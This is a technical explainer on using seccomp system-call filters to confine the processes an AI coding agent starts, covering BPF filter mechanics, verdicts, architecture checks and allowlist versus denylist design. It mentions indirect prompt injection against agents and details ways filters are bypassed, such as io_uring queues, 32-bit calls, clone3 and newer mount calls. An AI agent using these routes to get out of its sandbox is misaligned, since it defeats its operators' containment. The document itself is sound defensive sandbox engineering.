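# Seccomp system-call filters for AI agent processes: choosing a minimal profile

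## System calls and the processes an AI agent starts

Seccomp, short for "secure computing", is a Linux kernel feature that lets a process permanently give up the ability to make chosen system calls, which are requests to the kernel. Web browsers use it to confine the code that draws web pages, Android and Docker apply it to the programs they run, and developers of AI agents now apply it to the commands a language model chooses. Whoever applies seccomp writes a list of rules called a profile, and the hard part for an agent is deciding how short that list can be while still letting the agent do its work.

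### The kernel and its calls

The kernel is the core program of an operating system. It controls the disk, network card and memory, and shares them among all other programs. Each running program is a process, and the processor runs it in a restricted mode where it can do little besides compute on its own memory. To open a file, connect to another machine or start another program, the process has to send the kernel a request, called a system call.

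A system call consists of a number and up to six arguments. On x86-64, the 64-bit architecture of Intel and AMD processors, the program puts the number in one register and the arguments in up to six others (Chromium's *Linux System Call Table* gives the layout). It then executes an instruction that switches the processor into kernel mode. The kernel looks up the number, runs the matching function and leaves the result in the register that held the number. Programmers normally use a wrapper in the C library, such as `chdir()` for changing directory, which fills the registers, makes the call and passes any error back (Linux man-pages, *syscalls(2)*).

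The system call `connect`, number 42, opens a connection to another machine. Its arguments are the number of a socket the program already holds, a pointer to the destination address in memory, and the length of that address. Similarly, `execve`, number 59, which replaces the running program with another, takes pointers to the file name, the arguments and the environment. A seccomp filter can read the registers that hold these pointers but not the memory they point to, so no profile can filter `connect` by destination address or `execve` by file name.

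Some operations need no system call at the moment they happen. A program can read a file mapped into its memory with ordinary instructions, although it needed system calls to open and map the file first. Reading the clock often needs no call either, because the kernel places code for this inside each process. Neither shortcut lets a process open a new file or connection, or start a program.

The Linux kernel's x86-64 system-call table for a release candidate of version 6.12, in the copy at TOMOYO Linux's *Linux/arch/x86/entry/syscalls/syscall_64.tbl*, has 375 names for ordinary 64-bit programs. Seventeen have no working code. Developers had added about ten more calls by January 2026, so a current kernel offers roughly 370 working calls. Other architectures number the calls differently and have somewhat different lists.

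The number of calls is only a rough guide to the attack surface, which is the kernel code that a process can cause to run. Someone who controls a process cannot exploit a bug in kernel code that the process cannot reach. But a single call can lead to a great deal of code. *Adding a New System Call*, in the Linux kernel documentation, advises contributors to consider first whether a new function could be a file system or a device instead, and programs reach those through existing calls. `ioctl` is the extreme case because its second argument selects a command, and different devices have different commands.

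### From one request to a tree of processes

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) use the software developer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model usually runs on a provider's servers and only returns text. A program on the user's machine, called the harness, exchanges messages with the model and starts the commands specified in its replies. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the instructions, the task and the record of earlier steps. If the reply contains a tool request, the harness executes it locally and adds the output to the record. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer.

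The most general of these tools is the shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The terminal agent described in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) has to run arbitrary shell commands to test and build software. Each process that the harness starts to run one command or script is a tool process, and a tool process can start others. On Linux, a process usually starts another program by calling `clone` (or its relatives `fork` and `vfork`) to make a child process, then `execve` to load the program into it. These processes form a tree with the harness at the top. Sub-agents can fit into the same tree. *Quine* (2026) describes a design in which every agent is an ordinary process, and an agent delegates work by forking a child.

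Suppose a user asks an agent to run the tests of a Python project with one component in C, and the model answers with the command `make test`. The table below follows that command down the process tree, as an illustration rather than a recorded trace. The call names are real, but the exact set varies with the C library, the tool versions and the tests.

| Process | What it does | Typical calls |
|---|---|---|
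| Harness | Exchanges messages with the model | `socket`, `connect`, `sendto`, `recvfrom` |
| Harness | Opens a channel for the output and starts a shell | `pipe2`, `clone`, `dup2`, `execve` |
| Shell | Loads its libraries, starts `make` and waits for it | `openat`, `read`, `mmap`, `mprotect`, `clone`, `execve`, `wait4` |
| `make` | Compares file dates and starts the compiler | `newfstatat`, `vfork`, `execve` |
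| Compiler, assembler, linker | Read source code and write the compiled component | `openat`, `read`, `write`, `lseek`, `chmod`, `unlink` |
| Package manager | Downloads a missing library, unpacks it and may run its install script | `socket`, `connect`, `mkdir`, `rename`, `execve` |
| Python interpreter | Finds the test files and runs them | `getdents64`, `getrandom`, `futex`, `clone3` |
| A test with its own web server | Accepts connections from the same machine | `bind`, `listen`, `accept4` |

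When a process finishes, it calls `exit_group`, its parent collects the exit status, and the harness reads the output and passes it to the model. Some processes keep running, and one of them, such as a development server, may start file watchers of its own. The harness in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* therefore stops a background task by signalling the whole process group, waiting five seconds and then killing any processes that remain.

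The harness could inspect only the string `make test`. According to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a harness can check a command before it starts but cannot see or control what happens once a subprocess takes over, and attackers exploit this gap by using a permitted tool to reach a forbidden one. The compiler and the install script still make their system calls directly to the kernel, where a filter can check them. A child process inherits its parent's filters and keeps them when it loads a new program, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*. A filter that the harness installs just before it starts the shell therefore covers the shell and every process below it in the table.

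### What the agent might run

By default, a process started by an AI agent has the same permissions as the user who launched the agent, so it can read that user's private keys and send them anywhere the user could.

Coding agents run code that usually nobody has read, such as a script the agent has just written or an install script that runs as soon as the agent installs a library. This code can do harm even without an attacker. An attacker can also plant instructions in something the model reads, such as a repository, a pull request, a project's history or the reply of an external tool server, and the model acts on them. NVIDIA's security team calls this technique, known as indirect prompt injection, the primary threat to coding agents. The common remedy is to ask the user to approve each action, but the team warns that people get used to approving without reading.

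Pirch and colleagues go further and treat the model as completely untrusted, just as an operating system has to stay secure when a user falls for a phishing message. Their attacker has no access to the machine or its hardware, but knows the agent's source code and default configuration, and can place content in the files, websites and add-on "skills" that the agent consumes. They think making models resistant to such manipulation is infeasible for the foreseeable future. They base this judgement on a large literature of attacks, not a proof, but a defence that works whatever the model does is worth having even if they are too pessimistic.

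The paper's evidence comes from OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with more than 100 registered vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025, and from similar systems. The paper excludes coding agents on the ground that their environments are more tightly controlled. This difference matters little for choosing a seccomp profile, because a coding agent with a shell also runs code that nobody has read.

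The cautious assumption is that an attacker fully controls one tool process and can make any call with any arguments. A seccomp filter does little to protect what the user's own rights already expose, because reading a key file and sending it over the network takes only ordinary calls that a package manager also needs. NVIDIA's three mandatory controls address that danger directly by restricting network destinations, writes outside the project directory and writes to the agent's configuration. NVIDIA mentions kernel exploits only among the risks that its recommended controls reduce. A seccomp filter helps mainly against these exploits, by stopping privilege escalation, in which a process gains rights it did not have, usually those of root.

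### Root, and the ways of dividing it

Root is the account with user ID 0. The kernel skips most permission checks for it, so a root process can normally read any file, load new code into the kernel and take over any other account. Ordinary users gain root access in controlled ways, mainly through programs such as `sudo` that run with the rights of the file's owner rather than those of the user who starts them.

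Linux also splits root's rights into about forty capabilities, which a process can hold separately. One allows it to configure the network, another to load kernel modules. `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` covers so many unrelated operations, including mounting file systems, that holding it comes close to being root. An ordinary user's processes normally have no capabilities, so if one tries to mount a file system, the kernel rejects the call early.

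A user namespace gives an ordinary process root-like powers inside a separate environment. The process appears there as user 0 with a full set of capabilities, but its rights outside the namespace do not change. Many Linux distributions let any user create a user namespace, though some restrict this. The new powers apply only to things that belong to the namespace, such as a private network configuration, but they let the process run kernel code that capability checks would otherwise block. This increases the process's attack surface, and a bug in that code could break the separation between the namespace and the rest of the machine.

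A container is a combination of kernel features rather than a single one. Software such as Docker builds it from several kinds of namespace and from control groups. Namespaces give a group of processes their own view of files, processes and network, and control groups cap their use of memory and processor time. The software usually also withholds many capabilities and adds a seccomp profile. All containers on a machine share the host's kernel, whereas a virtual machine runs its own. An agent inside a container has a narrower view of the system, but its system calls still go to the kernel that everything else on the host depends on.

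### From four calls to programmable filters

Andrea Arcangeli devised seccomp in 2005 for simpler untrusted code than the programs an AI agent starts. He intended it for public grid computing, where people lend processor time to strangers' programs that only need to calculate. A process that entered what is now called strict mode could then make only four system calls: `read` and `write` on files it already had open, `sigreturn` to resume after an interruption, and `exit`. Shells and compilers cannot run in this mode because they need to open files. Few people used the feature, and in 2009 Linus Torvalds, who leads kernel development, doubted that anyone did.

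Programmable filters, introduced in 2012, let a process supply a small program that the kernel runs at each system call, so the process can choose which calls to allow. Chrome applied such filters that year to its Flash plug-in and then to its page renderers, and the remote-login software OpenSSH adopted them too. The developers of these programs know their own code and can work out which calls it needs. The list is much harder to write for a tool process, because it runs whatever commands the model generates.

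The Linux kernel documentation says that "system call filtering isn't a sandbox". It describes filtering as a tool for sandbox developers to minimise the kernel surface that a program can reach, and leaves rules about a program's logical behaviour and information flow to other mechanisms. *ClawLess* (2026), a security design for agents, shows one reason for this division: a permission such as "may read this file" matches no single call, and the permission that a call requires can depend on its arguments. *Sandlock* (2026), a sandbox for agent code, therefore uses seccomp as one part among several. It compiles its fixed rules into a seccomp filter and rules for Landlock, a Linux feature that lets a process restrict its own access to files and network ports. A small supervising process makes the decisions that depend on what happens at run time.

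## How a seccomp filter decides a call

When a process requests a system call, the kernel runs the seccomp filter before carrying out the call. The filter receives a small record describing the request and returns a 32-bit number that contains its decision. It cannot access anything outside the record, and it keeps no state between calls.

### The record and the program that reads it

The record is a read-only structure called `seccomp_data`. It takes up 64 bytes, with the fields in the order that Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)* gives:

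| Offset in bytes | Field | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | `nr` | The number of the call |
| 4 | `arch` | A code for the architecture whose calling convention the process used |
| 8 | `instruction_pointer` | The address of the instruction that made the call |
| 16 to 63 | `args[0]` to `args[5]` | The six arguments, 8 bytes each |

The instruction pointer is of little use for filtering tool processes. A filter could use it to accept calls only from one region of a program's code, but a profile that relies on this should also restrict `mmap` and `mprotect`, because a process can use them to create or change such regions. However, almost every program needs both calls to load its libraries.

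Filters use classic BPF (Berkeley Packet Filter), a small instruction set from the early 1990s, originally used to select network packets. According to rahalkar.dev's *Seccomp-BPF*, it runs on a virtual machine with a 32-bit accumulator for the value being examined, a second register for addressing and sixteen slots of scratch memory. Each instruction contains an operation code, a constant and two jump distances, one for when a comparison succeeds and one for when it fails. Jumps only go forward, so a filter cannot loop and always finishes.

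The kernel checks the filter when a process installs it, and rejects it if it has more than 4,096 instructions or reads beyond the end of the record. *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF* (Jia, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the kernel then translates the filter into extended BPF (eBPF), a newer and more powerful instruction set, because the tools for eBPF produce faster machine code. The process still has to supply the filter in classic BPF and can't use eBPF's extra features.

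### The eight verdicts

The upper 16 bits of the returned number hold the verdict and the lower 16 hold data, such as an error code. In decreasing order of precedence, the verdicts are:

| Verdict | What the kernel does | What happens to the calling program |
|---|---|---|
| `KILL_PROCESS` | Ends the whole process without running the call | It cannot catch the signal or clean up. Its parent learns that the signal SIGSYS ended it |
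| `KILL_THREAD` | Ends only the thread that made the call | The other threads continue, possibly with corrupt shared data |
| `TRAP` | Sends SIGSYS to the thread without running the call | A signal handler can supply a result of its own. Without a handler the process dies |
| `ERRNO` | Skips the call and returns the error code in the data | The call fails like any other, for example with "Operation not permitted" |
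| `USER_NOTIF` | Suspends the call and passes it to a supervisor | It waits for the supervisor's answer, or gets "not implemented" if there is no supervisor |
| `TRACE` | Notifies a debugger attached through `ptrace` | It gets the result the debugger arranges, or "not implemented" if there is no debugger |
| `LOG` | Logs the call, then runs it | The call works normally |
| `ALLOW` | Runs the call | The call works normally |

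If a filter returns a verdict that the kernel does not recognise, the kernel kills the process. A profile that uses a newer verdict therefore fails safely on an old kernel, but the kernel kills every program that triggers that verdict.

A filter usually refuses a call either by ending the process (`KILL_PROCESS`) or by returning an error code (`ERRNO`). Korchagin, in *Sandboxing in Linux with zero lines of code*, advises ending the process as generally the safest response. An error code leaves hostile code running and free to try something else. But ordinary programs often try a call and manage without it if it fails, and an agent runs many programs that nobody tested against the profile. Killing them at their first unlisted call would break commands that would otherwise have worked.

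The program cannot tell a filter's error code from a genuine one. Korchagin showed this with a small program that calls `uname` to get the operating system's name. When the filter returned the code for a network failure, the program reported "Network is down", although `uname` does not use the network. Such messages reach an agent's model in the command output, so a badly chosen code may lead the agent to try to fix something that isn't broken. An error code of zero is worse, because the program continues as if the call had succeeded.

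### One filter, instruction by instruction

The following filter allows `socket` calls only for local sockets, which connect processes on the same machine. On x86-64, `socket` is system call number 41. Its first argument is the address family, which is 1 for local sockets (`AF_UNIX`), 2 for IPv4 and 10 for IPv6.

| No. | Instruction | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Load the 4 bytes at offset 4 (`arch`) | 1 |
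| 1 | Compare with `0xC000003E`, the code for x86-64 | Equal: 2. Otherwise: 9 |
| 2 | Load the 4 bytes at offset 0 (`nr`) | 3 |
| 3 | Test whether the number is greater than `0x3FFFFFFF` | Greater: 9. Otherwise: 4 |
| 4 | Compare with 41 (`socket`) | Equal: 5. Otherwise: 8 |
| 5 | Load the 4 bytes at offset 16 (lower half of `args[0]`) | 6 |
| 6 | Compare with 1 (`AF_UNIX`) | Equal: 8. Otherwise: 7 |
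| 7 | Return `ERRNO` with the code EPERM, "not permitted" | End |
| 8 | Return `ALLOW` | End |
| 9 | Return `KILL_PROCESS` | End |

Suppose a test program tries to create a local socket. The record contains the x86-64 architecture code, system call number 41 and a first argument of 1. Instructions 1, 3 and 4 let execution continue to the next line, instruction 5 loads the first argument, and instruction 6 jumps to `ALLOW`. The kernel then creates the socket.

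If the program asks for an IPv4 socket, execution follows the same path up to instruction 6. The accumulator now holds 2, so the filter reaches instruction 7. The program gets "Operation not permitted", and the kernel never runs its code for creating the socket.

Suppose a 32-bit program tries to create an IPv4 socket. It uses the older i386 convention, in which `socket` is number 359, and the record contains the architecture code `0x40000003`. This code does not match the one in instruction 1, so the filter jumps to instruction 9, which ends the process.

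Instruction 5 loads half an argument because classic BPF in seccomp works only in 4-byte words. The filter should check only the lower half here, because the kernel treats the address family as a 32-bit integer and ignores the upper half of the register, although the filter's record contains all 64 bits. A rule that refused family 2 by comparing all 64 bits would miss a value with 2 in the lower half and a nonzero upper half, and the kernel would still open an internet socket. When an argument uses all 64 bits, the filter has to load and check both halves.

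OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a rule of this kind. Its filter originally blocked local sockets too, by mistake, which stopped a Rust code checker from running. According to the change log in *linux sandbox* (2025), the developers corrected the rule in August 2025 and at the same time permitted `recvfrom`, which receives data from a socket. They considered this safe because the process could not open new internet sockets, but noted that they should still check whether it could inherit one that was already open. A rule on `socket` does not affect a connection that the harness leaves open when it starts the tool process.

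The right rule for a call's arguments depends on the rest of the sandbox. *linux sandbox* (2026) records that Codex later gained a second mode with the opposite rule. In this mode, the tool process runs in its own network namespace, and its traffic leaves only through a proxy. The filter permits internet sockets and refuses local ones, presumably because a local socket could reach services on the host without going through the proxy.

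The example filter is too permissive to use as a profile. It allows every call except `socket`, including `io_uring_setup`, which gives a process another way to open sockets.

### Why the filter checks the architecture first

An x86-64 processor can run programs under three calling conventions: the normal 64-bit one, the 32-bit i386 one, and x32, which combines 64-bit instructions with 32-bit pointers. The same system call can have a different number in each, so the sample program *seccomp multiarch.c* has to define separate numbers for `mq_notify`. A process can also change convention by loading a program built for another one.

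Without instructions 0 and 1, the filter would have allowed the 32-bit program's call. The call's number, 359, differs from 41, so instruction 4 would have jumped to `ALLOW` and the kernel would have opened an internet socket. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the biggest pitfall in using seccomp is filtering on the system call number without checking the architecture.

x32 has the same architecture code as ordinary x86-64, so checking `arch` does not distinguish them. x32 call numbers have bit 30 set, which makes them at least `0x40000000`, and instruction 3 catches these. A denylist needs this extra test, but an allowlist that compares exact numbers would refuse x32 calls anyway because none of them is on the list. Kernels before Linux 5.4 also had a fault that let some x32 calls work under numbers 512 to 547, without bit 30, so a denylist for those kernels has to refuse that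 range as well.

A harness that must run 32-bit programs can include a separate set of rules for i386. Most agents don't need 32-bit programs, and killing processes that make i386 system calls stops them from using the kernel's whole 32-bit entry path.

### What a process must give up before installing a filter

A process must set `no_new_privs` before it can install a filter, unless it has the `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` capability in its user namespace. The `no_new_privs` flag stops the process and its descendants from gaining privileges by running another program.

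An unprivileged process must set `no_new_privs` before it installs a filter, because a filter can make a blocked call appear to succeed. Some programs start with root's rights and call `setuid` to give them up before doing anything risky. A hostile user could install a filter that skips `setuid` and returns zero, then start such a program, which would continue as root as if it had become an ordinary user. With `no_new_privs` set, the program never receives root's rights. This also stops `sudo` from working inside an agent's sandbox, which is usually what the developer wants.

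A harness would normally create a child process, which sets `no_new_privs`, installs the filter, and then calls `execve` to become the shell. The harness itself stays unfiltered. According to *linux sandbox*, Codex's developers had to change their code to set `no_new_privs` before installing their seccomp and Landlock restrictions, because the kernel could otherwise reject the restrictions.

A less obvious drawback of doing without no_new_privs is that the filter has to permit more calls. Jia and colleagues describe how runc, the program Docker uses to start containers, must then install the filter while it still has `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, before it drops its privileges and starts the container's program. The filter therefore has to permit the calls runc needs for these last steps, such as `capset`, which changes a process's capabilities, and the contained program can use them too. If the harness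 uses no_new_privs, it can install the filter last and permit only `execve` for the start, which a tool process that runs a shell needs anyway.

### Inheritance and stacking

A filter applies to the thread that installs it and to every thread or child process that thread later starts. Other threads that already exist in the process stay unfiltered unless the caller sets the TSYNC flag. The kernel then attaches the filter to all threads of the process, or to none if one of them has already added a different filter. Installing the filter in a new child process that has only one thread avoids leaving existing threads unfiltered.

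A process may add more filters if its existing ones permit `seccomp` or `prctl`. The kernel then runs all of them at each call, newest first, and applies the verdict with the highest precedence. If two filters both return `ERRNO`, the program receives the newer filter's error code. For example, if a harness's filter returns `ERRNO` for `mount` and a sub-agent inside the sandbox installs a filter that allows everything, `mount` still fails because `ERRNO` outranks `ALLOW`. The same ordering can cause problems for the harness's developer, because a supervisor is not notified of a call that another filter refuses outright. The filters on a thread may total at most 32,768 instructions, counting four extra for each existing filter.

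The kernel offers no way to remove a filter. If it did, an attacker who took over a process could remove the filter too. A filter installed when a process starts must therefore permit every call the process will ever need. Jia and colleagues report that the web server Nginx needs 52 different calls while starting and 93 while serving pages, with 36 in both groups. Its initial filter must permit all 109. After startup, the server can add a second filter that blocks the 16 calls it no longer needs, but it cannot block the calls used only for serving during startup and allow them later.

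*SysComb* (Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues, 2026) avoids this limit by replacing seccomp with eBPF programs that run in the kernel. These programs switch between lists as a server moves from one phase to the next, and they reject any sequence of phases that did not occur in earlier traced runs. Across nine server applications, the lists for the startup phase were on average 35% shorter than a single list for the whole run. The system needs root to load its programs, and a privileged attacker could tamper with them unless another mechanism protects them. It also needs information about each program's phases, which a harness does not have for a script that a model has just written.

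An agent harness cannot widen the profile of a running tool process. If a command fails because the profile blocks a system call it needs, the harness has to rerun the command in a new child process with a different filter. The unfiltered harness has to create that child itself, because any child of the filtered process would inherit the old filter.

### What the filter cannot read

The pointer limit that applies to `connect` and `execve` also applies to `openat`, which opens files. The filter receives the address of the path but not the path. It can check whether the program is opening the file for reading or writing, because the third argument contains the access mode as a number. The newer call `openat2` puts the access mode in a structure in memory, so the filter receives only the structure's address.

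A seccomp filter cannot follow pointers, and this prevents a check-then-use race, in which data changes between being checked and being used. Suppose a filter could follow a pointer and found the path of a harmless file. A second thread in the same process could write a different path to the same address before the kernel read it, and the kernel would open the second file. Older systems that checked calls in a separate program, such as Janus and Ostia, were prone to these races. The numbers in `seccomp_data` come from registers that the kernel saved on entry, which another thread cannot change.

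A filter cannot enforce a rule about anything behind a pointer. It also has no record of earlier calls and no clock, so it cannot permit `execve` once and refuse it afterwards, limit how often a process makes a call, or refuse a call only when it follows another. Jia and colleagues built an experimental kernel with eBPF filters to make such rules possible, and showed that limiting the number of calls could stop some real kernel exploits. Kernel developers did not accept the change. Corbet (2020) reports in *Constant-action bitmaps for seccomp()* that security developers feared eBPF would add new vulnerabilities, particularly because unprivileged processes can load seccomp filters. The eBPF maintainers also did not want seccomp to constrain eBPF's development.

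Rules about files belong in mechanisms such as Landlock rather than in a seccomp filter, because these mechanisms check access after the kernel has worked out which file the call refers to. A seccomp filter runs earlier, so it can block a call before it reaches a bug in the kernel code that runs ahead of those checks.

### Why clone3 gets "not implemented"

The pointer limit causes the most trouble with the calls that create processes and threads. `clone` (number 56) creates both, and the flags in its first argument specify what the new process shares with its parent. Some flags create new namespaces, including user namespaces. A filter can block these uses by taking the bitwise AND of the flags and the mask `0x7E020000`, which has a bit set for each of seven namespace flags, and permitting the call only if the result is zero.

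`clone3`, number 435, does the same work as `clone` but takes the address of a structure that contains the flags, so a filter can only permit `clone3` completely, including the creation of user namespaces, or refuse it completely. The same limit affects QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines. Its filter checks the flags of `clone` to permit new threads but not new processes. Berrangé, in *seccomp*, concluded that QEMU's only option was to block `clone3` entirely.

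A program can fail if a filter refuses a call with the wrong error code. In 2021 the GNU C library (glibc), which most Linux programs use, began to try `clone3` first when creating a thread. If the call returned ENOSYS ("not implemented"), glibc fell back to `clone`, as it would on an older kernel. It treated any other error as fatal. Docker's default profile had no rule for `clone3`, so the filter returned EPERM ("not permitted") and programs in the containers could not create threads.

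runc already had a rule meant to prevent this, according to GitHub's *[20.10 backport] seccomp*. Linux assigns call numbers roughly in sequence, so runc returned ENOSYS for any number higher than the highest in the profile, on the assumption that the call was newer than the profile. But Docker's profile already named some calls with numbers above 435. The rule therefore did not apply to `clone3`, and the old default of EPERM did. Docker 20.10.10 fixed the fault by listing `clone3` explicitly with ENOSYS. glibc then falls back to `clone`, where the filter can check the flags.

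Returning ENOSYS for every refused call would avoid such cases. FreeIPA, an identity-management project whose tests failed in the same way, changed its profile to do this (FreeIPA's *[azure] clone3 and glibc 2.34 in container*). Aleksa Sarai, a maintainer of runc, argued against making it the default because people had written existing profiles assuming that refused calls return EPERM. He considered ENOSYS unworkable for calls such as `clone` and `unshare` in those profiles. A participant in runc's GitHub discussion also thought ENOSYS was a poor return value for calls that a profile blocks on purpose.

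ENOSYS and EPERM both stop the call, so the choice affects only what the program does next. A new agent profile can sensibly return ENOSYS for calls newer than the profile and for `clone3`, where programs have an older call to fall back on. EPERM suits long-established calls that the profile deliberately refuses, such as `mount`, since programs already expect that failure when they lack the privilege. In the glibc discussion in Sourceware's *RFC*, one contributor pointed out that tools other than glibc also cannot tell when to fall back. Berrangé noted that QEMU may have to reconsider its solution if Linux ever supports an architecture that offers only `clone3`.

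### What libseccomp adds

Few developers write BPF instructions by hand. The libseccomp library lets a program choose a default verdict, add rules that refer to calls by name, and load the resulting filter. The library looks up the call numbers for each architecture and generates the architecture check and the jumps. With libseccomp, the worked filter needs a default of `ALLOW` and one rule that refuses `socket` when its first argument is not `AF_UNIX`.

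The developer still has to know which system calls a program makes, since a C function does not always make the system call of the same name. For example, `fork` calls `clone`, and since version 2.26 glibc's `open` calls `openat`, so a rule on `open` alone has no effect on programs that use the newer library.

Updating libseccomp can also change a filter's behaviour without a change to the profile. A bug report on Launchpad, Ubuntu's bug tracker, describes how this could happen with runc. A profile may name calls too new for the installed libseccomp to have numbers for. An update that adds those numbers also raises the highest number in the filter, so some calls that previously returned ENOSYS may then return EPERM. Explicitly listing a sensitive call such as `clone3` protects it from this change.

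### What a filter costs

A simple filter compares the call number with one listed number after another, so a long profile slows every call. Since Linux 5.11, the kernel has avoided most of this work with a cache, which it fills when a process installs a filter. For each call number on each supported architecture, the kernel simulates the filter and tracks which fields it reads. If the filter returns `ALLOW` after reading only the number and the architecture, the result is always the same, so the kernel sets a bit for that call. When the call is made later, the kernel checks the bit and skips the filter. Refused calls never get a bit, so the filter still runs for them. In the worked example, ordinary x86-64 calls such as `read` get a bit, but `socket` does not because the result depends on an argument.

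Zhu (2020), in *seccomp*, timed the short call `getpid` while developing the cache. The call took 646 nanoseconds without a filter and 675 with one or two filters whose answer was in the cache. When the kernel had to run the filters in full, it took 732 nanoseconds with three filters and 752 with four, so each extra filter added about 20 nanoseconds. Kees Cook, who maintains seccomp, wrote in the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'seccomp-v5.11-rc1'* that the cache makes the overhead of many real filters constant, whatever their length.

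Jia and colleagues measured a longer profile, one that refused 245 calls, using the similar call `getppid`:

| Method | Processor cycles per call | Added cycles |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 244 | |
| Kernel's cache | 298 | 53 |
| libseccomp, comparisons arranged as a binary tree | 329 | 85 |
| libseccomp, default arrangement | 493 | 249 |
| Supervisor through user notification | 15,045 | 14,801 |

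These calls do almost no work, so the relative slowdown is close to the worst case. On a 3 GHz processor, a build that makes ten million calls would take about 0.2 seconds longer with the cache and 0.8 seconds longer with libseccomp's default filter. Both delays are too small, compared with the time a compiler or a model takes, to justify omitting a rule. Sending every call to a supervisor would add about 49 seconds to the same build. Jia and colleagues found that it cut the throughput of six server applications by 32% to 65%.

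## What makes a profile minimal

A minimal profile permits every system call that the accepted workloads make and no others. An accepted workload is a command, with its inputs, that the operator has decided must succeed, such as `make test` in a particular project. If C(w) is the set of calls that workload w makes over all its runs, including the runs that hit an error, the minimal profile for n workloads is the union of their sets:

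M = C(w₁) ∪ C(w₂) ∪ … ∪ C(wₙ)

The union is valid only for a specific kernel, C library and processor architecture. Accepting another workload can enlarge the union but never shrink it. If the profile has argument rules, each set contains kinds of request instead of call names, so opening a local socket and opening an internet socket are separate members.

In practice the union is slightly too large, because programs sometimes make calls they don't need. For example, C(w) includes `clone3` for any program that creates threads through a recent glibc, although glibc can fall back to `clone`. A profile author can remove such a call after testing the fallback.

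### The same program after an upgrade

Since version 2.35, released in 2022, glibc has called `rseq` whenever a thread starts, to register the thread for a technique that speeds up access to per-processor data. An older program loads the machine's current glibc, so it starts making this call after an upgrade even though its own code hasn't changed. If the old profile returns an error for `rseq`, glibc continues without the feature, but if the profile kills the process instead, every program that loads the new glibc dies before running any of its own code.

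A kernel upgrade can also change which system calls a program needs. A program that uses glibc's `closefrom` function to close its spare files needs one call, `close_range`, on a recent kernel. On a kernel that lacks it, glibc lists the open files and closes them one at a time, which takes several other calls. The list also depends on the architecture. 64-bit ARM never had `open`, `fork` or `mkdir`, so programs there use `openat`, `clone` and `mkdirat`. A container image fixes the C library and the tools but not the host's kernel, so a profile tested on one machine may need changes on another, even with the same image.

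### Calls, kernel code and danger

The number of calls a profile permits is a poor measure of how much it restricts an attacker, though people often compare profiles this way because calls are easy to count. Suppose a profile permits 200 calls and its author removes these twenty: `getpid`, `getppid`, `gettid`, `getuid`, `geteuid`, `getgid`, `getegid`, `getresuid`, `getresgid`, `getgroups`, `getpgrp`, `getpgid`, `getsid`, `getpriority`, `getrusage`, `getcpu`, `times`, `uname`, `sysinfo` and `umask`. The profile is 10% shorter and many programs no longer work, but an attacker has lost very little, since these calls mostly report or set a few values the kernel already holds.

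Removing only `io_uring_setup` would shorten the list by half a percent but improve security more. This call creates a queue that a process shares with the kernel and can use to request file and network operations without a separate system call for each. The kernel does not run the seccomp filter on queued operations, so a process can use them to bypass rules on ordinary calls. Docker blocks io_uring because attackers can exploit vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers. The two related calls, `io_uring_enter` and `io_uring_register`, are of little use to a process that has not inherited a queue and cannot create one.

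Another measure is how much kernel code a profile leaves reachable. A rule on a call's arguments can reduce that amount without changing the number of permitted calls. Docker's default profile permits `socket` but refuses the address family `AF_ALG`, which leads to the kernel's cryptographic code, because of a privilege-escalation bug (CVE-2026-31431). OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents, has a similar rule for netlink sockets, which programs use to exchange configuration data with the kernel. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, of the netlink protocols, the filter permits only the one for network routes, which programs need in order to list the machine's network addresses.

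A third measure is the number of dangerous calls that remain, which depends on the process's privileges. Of the 55 entries in Docker's table of blocked calls, 35 mention a Linux capability that already restricts the call or most of its uses. Blocking `reboot` or `swapon` therefore adds little protection for an ordinary tool process. Blocking `mount` adds more in a sandbox that permits user namespaces, because a process inside a user namespace can pass the capability check for `mount`.

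The kernel code a process can reach matters most for kernel exploits, but a profile doesn't show how much of it is reachable. It is sensible to first block calls with a history of serious bugs, then add argument rules to broad calls such as `socket`, and finally look for unused calls to remove.

### Allowlists and denylists

Linux 5.2 added a second way to mount file systems, through new calls such as `fsopen`, `fsmount` and `move_mount`. An older denylist that blocked `mount` would still have allowed all the new calls once the machine got the new kernel. ai-jail, a sandbox for coding agents, now blocks seven of the newer mount calls because they bypass a rule on `mount` alone. An allowlist blocks new calls by default, so a program that depends on one and has no fallback won't work until someone adds the call to the list.

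Library updates mostly cause trouble for allowlists, as `rseq` illustrates. A program under a denylist usually keeps working, but the denylist may become weaker. After glibc began using `clone3`, ai-jail's developers left the call unblocked to avoid breaking threaded programs. Their filter blocks `unshare`, one way to create a user namespace, but a process can still create one with `clone3`. According to a comment in the code, the namespaces built by bubblewrap, the program ai-jail uses for isolation, already prevent an escape by this route. That may be true, but a nested user namespace still increases the attack surface. The usual remedy, returning "not implemented" for `clone3` and checking the flags passed to `clone`, would close this gap.

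Omissions are also easier to notice in an allowlist than in a denylist. The allowlist for file-handling programs in sandbox-rs' *sandbox-seccomp 0.2.1* includes `rename` and `renameat` but omits `renameat2`. Recent versions of `mv` use `renameat2`, and the library kills violators by default, so a user would notice the omission the first time a command tried to rename a file. ai-jail's denylist includes `adjtimex`, which adjusts the system clock, but omits `clock_adjtime`, which can do the same. This omission is harmless because both calls need a capability that the tool process should lack. But it doesn't cause any command to fail, and a more serious omission would go unnoticed for the same reason.

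Trail of Bits, a security company, advises profile authors to treat equivalent calls alike, such as `seccomp` and `prctl`, either of which can install a filter. NVIDIA's documentation for OpenShell lists a rule against installing filters through `seccomp` but none for `prctl`. This gap can do little harm, because an extra filter cannot allow a call that the first one blocks. But it illustrates how hard it is to list every route to an operation, even for a large company documenting its own product.

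#### Why agent developers choose denylists

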